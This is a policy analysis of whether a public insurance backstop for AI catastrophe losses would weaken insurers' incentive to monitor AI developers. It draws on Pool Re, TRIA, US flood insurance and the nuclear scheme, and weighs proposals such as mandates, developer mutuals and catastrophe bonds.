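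This comparison overstates the change, because the £275 million appears to be the old limit for a single attack, while the later figures are limits for a whole year. Members' share has nearly doubled for one very large attack and has risen by about 31 per cent since 2019 for a year with several attacks.

The new system provides some evidence that insurers will retain more risk if they are charged less for doing so. Pool Re sets a minimum retention for each member and charges less if the member chooses a higher one. In the first year, it set the minimums at the level of the old single-attack retentions, presumably about £275 million in total, and members chose retentions totalling £452 million. The second increase is harder to interpret because Pool Re can change the minimums every year.

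Pool Re's own purchases of reinsurance have grown more slowly. i-law reports a three-year programme with 56 reinsurers, led by Munich Re, that began to pay once Pool Re had lost £400 million in a year on top of its members' retentions. The programme has grown from £2.4 billion in 2019 to £2.75 billion now, a rise of about 15 per cent, which is less than British inflation over the period. But Artemis reports that 65 reinsurers took part in the 2026 renewal, and Pool Re says the price fell by 14 per cent after allowing for changes in risk.

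These reinsurers also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which most American commercial policies exclude. They may be willing to because their total loss is capped and Pool Re's members and fund pay first.

Pool Re has also raised money from investors. In 2019 it sold the world's first terrorism catastrophe bond, which provided £75 million of cover, according to Pool Re's *Annual Report 2020* (2022). It now has two bonds of £100 million each. It sold the newer one in April 2026, during the war in Iran, at a lower interest rate than before.

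Jaffee and Russell (2007), in *Terrorism Insurance*, argued that permanent subsidised reinsurance removes every incentive to develop private alternatives. This history is evidence against that claim, since they counted Britain's scheme as permanent and investors were buying its bonds 12 years later. But the British scheme wasn't free, so it doesn't quite match the subsidised reinsurance they described. The Treasury has also pressed Pool Re to return risk to the market in exchange for keeping its guarantee, and Pool Re issued its first bond only 26 years after it was created. Private capital came back because a public body sought it, and individual insurers might not have done the same.

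Charging for the public layer may also have reduced the number of businesses with cover. Pool Re found that 19 out of 20 small and medium-sized businesses have no terrorism cover in their commercial policies. Its chief underwriting officer, Jonathan Gray, says cost has historically been the main obstacle to including it. Many owners don't realise they lack it, because insurers stopped including terrorism in standard policies in the early 1990s. Since April 2026 Pool Re has given member insurers a discount if they include it again at little or no extra cost. An insurer that doesn't cover a business against terrorism has no reason to check how well the business is protected from it.

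### Who checks the buildings?

British insurers have little of their own money at risk from any one attack. The £536 million they retain is split among more than 100 members, an average of about £5 million each, although the largest insurers retain far more. Few members could justify sending a security engineer to a customer's building to reduce a loss of that size, especially as the chance of an attack on any one building is tiny.

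Until 2025, insurers in Pool Re didn't need to price the risk themselves. Pool Re charged set rates by zone, with one zone for central London and another for other large cities and urban areas. Insurers could charge customers what they liked, but Willis Towers Watson's *Pool Re broadens its reach* (2018) notes that they tended to pass on Pool Re's rate plus a small amount for the risk they retained.

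This is probably the clearest sign in any of these schemes that public prices replaced private underwriting. After 25 years of set rates, insurers still had little use for skill in pricing terrorism risk. But this doesn't prove that Pool Re displaced that skill, because insurers had included terrorism in ordinary policies before 1992 and may never have priced it separately.

Pool Re rewarded owners who protected their buildings. It raised its discount for good security from 2.5 to 5 per cent in 2018, then to 7.5 per cent in 2020 (Insurance Journal, 2020). In 2022 the discount rose to 10 per cent for customers with more than £50 million of insured property who met a benchmark standard (Insurance Journal, 2022). To qualify, customers assessed themselves with Pool Re's free online tool, which was based on government advice (Pool Re, 2022).

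The discount shows that a public scheme can reward precautions, which TRIA doesn't do. But it relied on customers to report on their own security, a weakness it shared with cyber insurers' questionnaires. The discount was also small. An owner who paid £20,000 a year for terrorism cover would have saved £2,000, too little to pay for many barriers or guards. Pool Re reported that use of the tool grew by 40 per cent, but that doesn't show whether owners changed their security.

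Security discounts have probably not survived in the same form. Pool Re now charges each member a single premium, which it calculates by modelling everything the member covers. The only discounts listed in its *Scheme Guide* are for customers who accept a limit on their payout. The new method should reward underwriting better than the old one, because an insurer with safer buildings should pay less, but only if Pool Re's model takes account of a building's security. Pool Re has begun to score the sites of about 200 major policyholders, but the scores measure terrorists' intentions and capabilities, not the owners' defences.

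Pool Re also inspects some buildings itself. A specialist division wrote nine risk-management reports in the year to March 2025 and completed six projects for large policyholders the following year. These are small numbers for a pool that was reinsuring £2.3 trillion of property and business income, but it makes sense for the pool to do this work. It bears most of a large loss and can spread the cost of an inspector across all its members, none of which would pay for one alone.

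Gray expects more information to come from regulation. A 2025 law on protecting premises from terrorism, known as Martyn's Law, gives owners until 2027 to comply. If the security industry starts to rate their compliance, he thinks underwriters could use the ratings. British insurers would then be relying on someone else's checks, much as American nuclear insurers rely partly on the regulator.

France also has a terrorism pool, but with uniform rates. Jaffee and Russell noted in 2007 that the European schemes all charged for public reinsurance, partly because European Union rules would treat free cover as an illegal subsidy. They also noted that none of the schemes charged according to risk, which fits Trout's observation that France, unlike countries without national rates, did not develop a market for terrorism models.

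The French case suggests that a public charge does little to improve underwriting unless it varies with risk. But the evidence concerns models that estimate the damage from an attack, not whether insurers inspect their customers. Jaffee and Russell reasoned from economic theory that flat prices discourage precautions, but did not measure what owners or insurers did.

### Flood insurers with nothing at stake

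The US National Flood Insurance Program shifts much more of the risk to the government than either terrorism scheme does. Private companies sell its policies and deal with its customers, but the federal government bears all the losses. A company therefore saves nothing on claims if a customer raises a house above the flood level.

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, when private insurers offered little flood cover. Decades later, it was still almost the only source of flood insurance for homes and covered more than $1.2 trillion of property, according to Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky's *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (2013). This could be because the programme crowded out private insurers or because flood risk is uninsurable. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the government never left the market.

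The programme set premiums by broad flood zones, even though insurers and homeowners could find out more about a particular house (Bradt, Kousky and Wing, 2021). Suppose two houses in the same zone each pay $1,000 a year, but one has expected flood losses of $400 and the other $1,600. A private insurer that can tell them apart could offer to cover the first for $700. It would leave the second to the government, which would then collect $1,000 a year to cover expected losses of $1,600.

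A flat public price can therefore encourage private insurers to learn which houses are safe, but they use that knowledge to choose customers, and no house becomes safer as a result. To prevent this kind of selection, Pool Re requires its members to pass on all their terrorism business. The rule protects British taxpayers from being left with the worst risks, but it also removes one of the few ways an insurer could gain from telling good risks from bad.

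Federal flood prices have since moved closer to the risk of each property. In the example, the owner of the first house would now pay the government about $400, and the private insurer would lose that easy customer. The owner of the second house would pay about $1,600, so a private insurer with lower costs could compete for the policy. Private cover could grow or shrink, depending on which kind of house is more common. Its growth is therefore a poor measure of how much private cover the old prices had crowded out, and an even worse measure of whether insurers help customers prevent damage.

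### Do people insure less when they expect a rescue?

Congress hoped that flood insurance would replace disaster aid. The Cato Institute's *National Flood Insurance Program* explains that politicians find it hard to refuse aid to victims shown on the news. Selling insurance beforehand was supposed to make refusing easier.

Federal flood insurance doesn't seem to have replaced disaster relief. Kousky and her co-authors cite figures showing that federal relief covered 6.2 per cent of the damage from Hurricane Diane in 1955, but about 70 per cent after the hurricanes of 2005 and 75 per cent after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Most of that money went to local governments for rebuilding, not to homeowners who could have insured themselves. Even so, a formal scheme for one kind of loss didn't stop Congress from paying for others. An AI backstop meant to replace an unspoken promise of rescue might end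 up existing alongside it.

People who receive disaster aid may buy less insurance, but places with more insurance also need less aid. Economists have to separate these two effects to find out whether aid reduces insurance. An earlier study by Browne and Hoyt used state-level data and found that aid and insurance rose together. Kousky and colleagues object that it didn't separate the two effects and that it counted aid for every kind of disaster.

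The study uses political differences in federal disaster aid to estimate how aid affects flood insurance purchases. The federal government gives more aid in election years and to places that could decide an election. Election timing and a county's political make-up shouldn't otherwise affect how much flood insurance people buy, so if purchases fall in places that received extra aid for political reasons, the aid is probably the cause. The method would fail if elections changed people's insurance decisions in some other way, but it is hard to think of one that would have a strong effect.

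*Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) uses data on American households' flood insurance from 2000 to 2011. It finds that grants to households reduced the average amount of cover bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. That reduction is only about 3 per cent of average cover, but it is larger than the average grant of $2,984.

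The number of households with insurance didn't change, probably because people who receive aid have to buy a policy. Low-interest government loans had no consistent effect on insurance. That is mildly encouraging for schemes like Pool Re, in which the public money is a loan, although lending to a flooded household is very different from lending to a national pool of insurers.

Larger grants may reduce insurance cover more. The 2013 version, which covers only Florida, finds that average cover fell by nearly $18,700 in the areas with the largest grants and rose by more than $20,500 in those with the smallest. It suggests that people who receive a small grant learn that they can't depend on aid. If so, people who vaguely expect aid might buy less insurance than people who have seen how little it provides.

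Other studies disagree about how federal aid affects the number of people who buy flood insurance. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) find that federal money for clearing up and repairing public infrastructure reduces the share of households with flood insurance. By contrast, *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* finds that federal payouts in a county were followed by a 5.2 per cent rise in the number of policies and a 4.6 per cent rise in the total value insured. Some of those buyers may have had to insure as a condition of aid, and others may have been frightened by the flood. Since the total value rose by less than the number of policies, the average policy became slightly smaller, as Kousky and her co-authors would expect.

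These studies of disaster aid offer better evidence about an unspoken rescue promise than anything yet available for AI companies, but the match isn't close. They measure what people do after receiving aid, while the theory is about what people expect before a disaster. The sums are also much smaller. In 2012 a household could receive at most $31,900, and the average grant for home repairs was around $4,000, whereas a government rescue of an AI developer could run to billions.

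The flood studies also measure how much insurance people bought, and most of that insurance was federal. They don't measure private insurers' capital or whether anyone checked the houses, so the table doesn't show whether disaster grants affect monitoring.

| Scheme | Private retention | Public charge | Observed effect on capital | Observed effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool Re | £536 million a year across all members from April 2026 | Half of Pool Re's premiums and a quarter of its surplus | Members retain more, and private reinsurers and bond investors provide nearly £3 billion | Insurers mostly passed on set rates before 2025; the pool offered security discounts and inspects a few sites |
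| French terrorism pool | Shared through the pool | Uniform rates | Not measured | No market for terrorism models; inspections not measured |
| National Flood Insurance Program | None | Premiums, long set by broad zones | Almost no private cover for homes by 2013, but little before the programme either | Not measured, though sellers have no losses to prevent |
| US disaster grants to households | Not applicable | None | Households bought about 3 per cent less cover, most of it federal | Not measured |

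## Which backstop designs would leave insurers a reason to monitor?

A public backstop would probably do the least harm to monitoring if it began above the cover that insurers would sell anyway and paid only if someone had inspected the developer. By late 2026 no government appeared to have adopted a backstop for AI losses. Even with these terms, a backstop may not do much for monitoring, because insurers have so little money at stake in developers' safety. Compulsory insurance, or an insurer that the developers own together, could give insurers more at stake, with or without public money.

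### What has anyone proposed?

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but delay it until there is data on AI losses. Insurers would bear the first layer of losses. The industry would pay for the next through charges collected after a disaster, as nuclear reactor owners do, and federal money would come last. CSIS warns that a backstop created too early would be "authorized in the dark". It therefore proposes two cheaper steps first, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would build a database of AI incidents and state regulators would identify which AI losses businesses can no longer insure.

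CSIS also wants the law to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. It cites the aftermath of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as a warning. The drug company Merck and its insurers had a dispute worth about $1.4 billion over whether their war exclusion applied, and settled only in January 2024.

Trout and colleagues sketch a similar tower, with conventional insurers at the bottom, a mutual of AI developers in the middle and the state at the top. CSIS says they propose a private retention of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Those figures are close to today's nuclear layers, and Trout and colleagues call their tower's proportions illustrative, so the sizes are not a worked-out design. Both papers also place the government behind the nuclear industry's own layer, although the government no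 longer indemnifies large reactors. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, uses the same nuclear law as its model.

An earlier proposal, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), leaves insurers out. The government would indemnify developers directly so that it could influence their behaviour itself. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run.

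Officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that prove more common than respondents had predicted. For example, if 30 per cent of the experts put the yearly chance of a disaster above 1 per cent, but the group had predicted that only 15 per cent would, the experts who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly as long as most others do, and officials can score the answers without waiting for a disaster. A developer still has a reason to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when calculating its fee.

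Under this plan, the fee would have to replace insurers' monitoring. Trout criticises the old nuclear fee because it depended on a reactor's maximum power, so an owner couldn't lower it by taking more care. Yet his own fee would depend on computing power, and his sample survey question is about the risk from a model of a given size. A careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for models of equal size. He mentions individual fees, but those would require questions about each developer's safeguards, which few outsiders know well enough to judge.

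### What has become law?

Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October 2026 and was out of session until after the November elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's article doesn't mention a backstop.

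The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user must pay when a model causes harm. Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so if courts decided that developers owed nothing, a public backstop above their policies would have nothing to pay.

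TRIA could already reimburse insurers for an AI-assisted attack that the Treasury certified as terrorism, but not for an accident. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann questions whether TRIA could work even for catastrophic cyberterrorism. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) told the Treasury that TRIA was a useful model but that a cyber reinsurance programme would need a different structure.

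China has gone furthest in using insurance to promote AI. On 2 March 2026 its science and industry ministries, its financial regulator and its intellectual property office issued 20 guidelines on insurance for technology companies. According to CSIS, the agencies used the guidelines to name AI as a priority, call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised policies, and designate the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta and the Greater Bay Area as pilot regions.

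The Chinese guidelines don't seem to create a backstop, since CSIS describes no promise by the state to pay losses above a stated level. The state may still bear some losses as an owner, because it controls PICC, the largest property and casualty insurer. PICC's pilot AI policies cover claims over intellectual property, people's likenesses and reputations rather than catastrophes. Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44 per cent in 2025, but that was before the guidelines. The guidelines also aim to speed up the adoption of technology, and CSIS mentions no duty on insurers to inspect developers.

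### Where should the public layer begin?

A public backstop that begins above the policy limit doesn't change how much an insurer saves by monitoring, as in the earlier example of a $1 billion policy. The best evidence for this design is that American nuclear insurers inspected plants both while federal indemnity was in place and after it ended.

The right attachment point for AI is likely to change over time. Specialist insurers now offer at most $50 million of cover. Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few large ones might offer a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Yet Trout and colleagues think that businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030. If developers' cover grew as fast, a public layer beginning at $500 million might displace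 no private cover in 2027 but a good deal in 2030.

The attachment point also has to apply to a company that can reduce the risk. Suppose a fault in one model costs 10,000 businesses $1 million each, and 50 insurers share the policies equally. Each insurer loses $200 million. If one of them had paid to inspect the developer and prevented the fault, the other 49 would have received 98 per cent of the savings.

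Nuclear law avoids this problem by directing claims to the plant's operator. Trout and colleagues suggest that a statute could do the same for AI by making one party exclusively liable to victims. Without such a rule, every deployer's insurer could bear a large retention under a backstop and still have too little reason to inspect the developer.

### How much should an insurer keep?

TRIA's deductible of 20 per cent of relevant premiums would work badly for AI, because those premiums come mostly from other business. The table applies TRIA's terms to two hypothetical insurers that each pay a $500 million claim.

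| Insurer | Relevant premiums | Deductible | Insurer's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general carrier | $15 billion | $3 billion | $500 million |
| AI specialist | $50 million | $10 million | $108 million |

The carrier never reaches the public layer, while the specialist passes on almost four-fifths of the claim. This gives the specialist less reason to use its expertise, even though it knows more about AI than the carrier does. Counting only AI premiums wouldn't help, because a large carrier with $50 million of AI business would then have the same $10 million deductible. A better rule would set the retention as a share of the cover sold. At 60 per cent of each policy, both insurers would bear at least $300 million. A specialist that couldn't afford that would have to sell smaller policies or find partners.

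Some specialists bear little or none of the loss, with or without a backstop. Armilla, for example, is a managing general agent, a firm that underwrites policies on behalf of other insurers, and those insurers pay the claims. A backstop could require such agents to keep part of the risk, or to return some commission if claims were high. Otherwise even a large retention might fall on companies that don't test models themselves.

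An insurer also needs a reason to care how far a loss exceeds its retention, the amount it pays before the backstop applies. Suppose it sells a $2 billion policy and the government reimburses everything it pays above $500 million. It loses $500 million whether the claim is $600 million or $2 billion. If it must bear 20 per cent of the amount above $500 million, it loses $520 million on the smaller claim and $800 million on the larger one, so it gains from safeguards that limit the damage.

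There is little evidence that making insurers bear a share of losses improves safety. The Congressional Budget Office expected a higher share under TRIA to help only slightly, and nobody has measured the effect. An insurer can also reinsure its share, though the reinsurer would then have a reason to scrutinize the risk. Too large a share could make insurers exclude the worst risks, as most American commercial policies do with nuclear and biological attacks despite TRIA. A cap on the insurer's total loss would reduce that danger but weaken its incentive to prevent losses above the cap.

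### Can anyone set the fee?

Proposals for other risks favour charging for public cover. *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer* (Collier, Keys and Mulder, 2026) includes pricing risk among its three principles. BENS's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024) recommends a cyber scheme similar to Pool Re that would cost taxpayers nothing overall. But Pool Re long used set rates, which shows that a fee can pay for a scheme without rewarding careful underwriting.

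The obvious objection is that nobody knows how much an AI fee should be. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, which found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits in four databases grew by 29.7 to 62.2 per cent a year. Eling warns against treating these figures as estimates of insurers' losses, since they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that developers' restrictions on their most powerful models leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

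This is a serious problem for a government that wants to break even, but it matters less for monitoring. Suppose the government charges $20 million a year for a public layer and deducts $5 million if the developer's model has passed a demanding outside test. Even if the right fee were $2 million or $200 million, the discount would still make the test worth up to $5 million to whoever pays the fee.

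The discount could fail if developers learned to pass the test without becoming safer. The government could improve the test by using information insurers lack. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government share summary scores from its classified testing of models, for instance on whether the models help with biological weapons. Trout also argues that even a crude price, based on the size of a company's operations, would discourage developers from deploying models too fast or too widely. Such a price would do little to make each deployment safer.

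### When should it start, and how should it shrink?

Waiting for loss data, as CSIS recommends, would leave insurers fully exposed while they learned. But most of the early data would concern small failures. Thousands of reports of chatbots inventing refund policies would help an insurer price that mistake, yet be almost useless for pricing the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic. The most informative data on the largest losses would come from the disasters themselves. CSIS doesn't specify how much data would be enough.

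Trout and colleagues think waiting is dangerous. They warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slump and insurers suddenly withdrew. Congress might then create a backstop in a hurry, as it did after the September 11 attacks, when it charged insurers nothing in advance and required no safety measures.

Congress could instead write the backstop's terms now but delay its start until insurers were selling each developer, say, $500 million of catastrophe cover. Insurers that wanted public support would have to enter the market first. The law would need to specify what the policies must cover, or insurers could reach $500 million with policies that excluded every real catastrophe.

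A retention that rose on a schedule would gradually return risk to insurers. If it began at $500 million and rose by $250 million a year, it would reach $1.5 billion after four years. An insurer that expected the schedule to hold would have a reason to train inspectors early. Insurers kept selling terrorism cover while TRIA's trigger doubled in steps, and Pool Re's members have accepted higher retentions.

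However, the scheduled retention could rise faster than insurers' capacity to bear it. After inflation, American nuclear insurers offered less cover in 2019 than in 1957. If AI insurers' cover grew as slowly, a retention that rose every year would eventually drive them out of the market. Linking the increase to the amount of cover insurers offer would be safer, although they might then offer less to keep their retention low.

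### Making inspection a condition

Safety conditions can keep an insurer inspecting developers even when it has little of its own money at stake. Besides the security measures and transparency that Trout and colleagues suggest, the government could require insurers to arrange an independent test of each developer's models every six months.

CSIS would give such work to independent verification organisations, private bodies that government licenses to check AI systems against set standards. A 2026 Connecticut law allows a voluntary pilot with up to five of them from July 2027. Illinois and New York require frontier developers to obtain outside audits but don't license the auditors. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of these verifiers, paid for the CSIS paper.

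The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that licences and conflict-of-interest rules would keep verifiers honest, and that insurers relying on them would still have their own money at risk. A backstop weakens the second argument because it reduces how much an insurer can lose. An insurer with a small retention might accept a verifier's certificate and stop monitoring the developer itself.

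Cyber insurers' conditions led more firms to take basic precautions but revealed little about which firms were risky, while Pool Re's security discount relied on customers to assess their own security. Conditions are also hard to enforce after a disaster. If the government refused to pay because nobody had tested the model, the victims would suffer for the insurer's failure. The government could instead pay the victims and recover the money from whoever broke the condition.

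### Compulsory insurance without captives

None of these terms would matter much if developers kept buying small policies or insuring themselves. Trout therefore proposes an insurance mandate that he calls narrow, deep and restrictive. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Their policies would need limits of about $2 billion or more and couldn't exclude biological weapons, the failure of critical infrastructure or widespread harm from AI agents. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and couldn't be a developer's own captive insurer.

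Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that would require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm. Insurers would spread their attention over thousands of small policies, and the largest developers would use their captives. He expects this version to do little for safety.

The premium on a $2 billion policy would be large enough to pay for serious inspection. Insurers suggested to Trout that catastrophe cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If public cover began only above that policy's limit, the insurer would still have the full $2 billion at stake.

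Trout himself, however, expects the ordinary market to fail to supply coverage of this size. He would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they didn't. In such an association, regulators can make insurers pool a risk that they would otherwise refuse to cover. Either body would probably have a monopoly, so it could invest in safety without losing customers to cheaper rivals.

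A monopoly insurer could also resist higher standards. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. The insurer could limit claims by keeping normal practice undemanding, and might oppose a developer that tried to do better. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

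The ban on captives would also need careful drafting. An outside insurer could otherwise issue the policy and then pass nearly all of the risk to the developer's captive through reinsurance, which would comply with the ban but defeat its purpose. A mandate limited to catastrophes would also do nothing about losses such as copyright settlements. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

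### A mutual of rivals

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues that a developers' mutual would enforce standards, review incidents among its members and pool safety research. He co-founded AIUC, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance. Trout finds that nearly all prominent examples of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. But industries that form mutuals may already be unusually good at cooperating, so mutual ownership may not fully explain the safety gains.

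If five developers shared losses equally, a $10 billion accident at one of them would cost each $2 billion. The other four would have good reason to watch how their rival tested its models. But the developer at fault would pay $2 billion instead of $10 billion, so it would have less reason to be careful unless the others watched it well.

Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done. This would bring in expertise that insurers lack, but a developer would hesitate to show an unreleased model to a competitor's engineer. The mutual would probably need permanent inspectors with strict duties of secrecy. The mutual would also be vulnerable to a flaw common to all its members' models, and a public layer above it would be most useful for covering that risk. However, the members would all gain from persuading government to start that public cover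 at a lower level of losses.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds could raise some of the money from private investors instead of government. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that developers pay investors a yearly return on a fund that would cover damage from specified AI disasters. Part of each developer's payment would depend on an index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less.

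AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of the fund a year and would demand 10 to 14 per cent a year, which is the expected loss plus four to six times that amount. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could then support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million, which is small beside the losses that would call for a backstop. A developer that earned a 20 per cent discount would save only $2 million a year.

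Investors would rely on the index rather than inspect developers themselves, so the bonds would need much the same testing as insurance. The bonds would also lose money just as a disaster was pushing down AI companies' share prices. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow, while one based on a measurable event would pay quickly but might miss the real harm.

The price of a catastrophe bond could still help government set the fee for the public layer. AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers assume. But investors might also refuse because they couldn't understand the risk. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover, and that someone must assess the risk before investors can price it.

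### Rehearsing an AI disaster

The Treasury's yearly terrorism scenario is the easiest part of TRIA to copy, because an AI version wouldn't need a backstop. Carpenter and colleagues propose such an exercise. They accept that an AI disaster could spread much further than a terrorist attack and set off other disasters, but argue that insurers could reuse their estimates for similar events, such as a pandemic or a large cyberattack from another cause.

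For example, the Treasury could ask insurers what they would owe if a leading model gave corrupted output for three days. Many insurers don't know which models their customers use, so they would have to find out before they could answer. Doing so would improve their understanding of accumulation risk and might lead some to exclude it from their policies. The exercise wouldn't require anyone to test the model. It would work best if developers helped write the scenarios, because insurers have little idea which failures are plausible.

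### Would a temporary backstop end?

TRIA's repeated renewals suggest that an expiry date alone would not convince anyone that a backstop will end. Trout's 2024 plan includes an expiry date but also offers the option of making private companies take on more of the risk as they become able to. The nuclear scheme phased out federal indemnity for large reactors in this way, without Congress having to refuse a renewal.

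AI developers could likewise take over the government's layer of an AI scheme, but reactor owners took over the federal layer only once there were 80 large reactors to share it. A handful of developers might never be able to replace a layer of tens of billions of dollars. If they couldn't, the government would have to keep the layer or leave the largest losses uncovered.

### Could government monitor developers better itself?

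In 2024 Trout argued that insurers might control catastrophic AI risks better than public institutions then could, because agencies had fewer resources and no profit motive. That could change quickly. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. According to CSIS, it would also require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. An insurer could not pay for comparable work from the premiums on a $50 million policy.

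Government can also demand access that a developer would refuse an insurer, and run tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons, so it is probably the better inspector for the most extreme risks. Trout accepts that relying on private regulation could stunt government's own expertise.

But officials may lack the legal power to stop a dangerous release, or face political pressure not to use it. An insurer that received the government's test scores and had $2 billion at stake could still raise its price or refuse to renew. If the law required developers to have cover, a developer that was refused renewal would have to find another insurer to comply.
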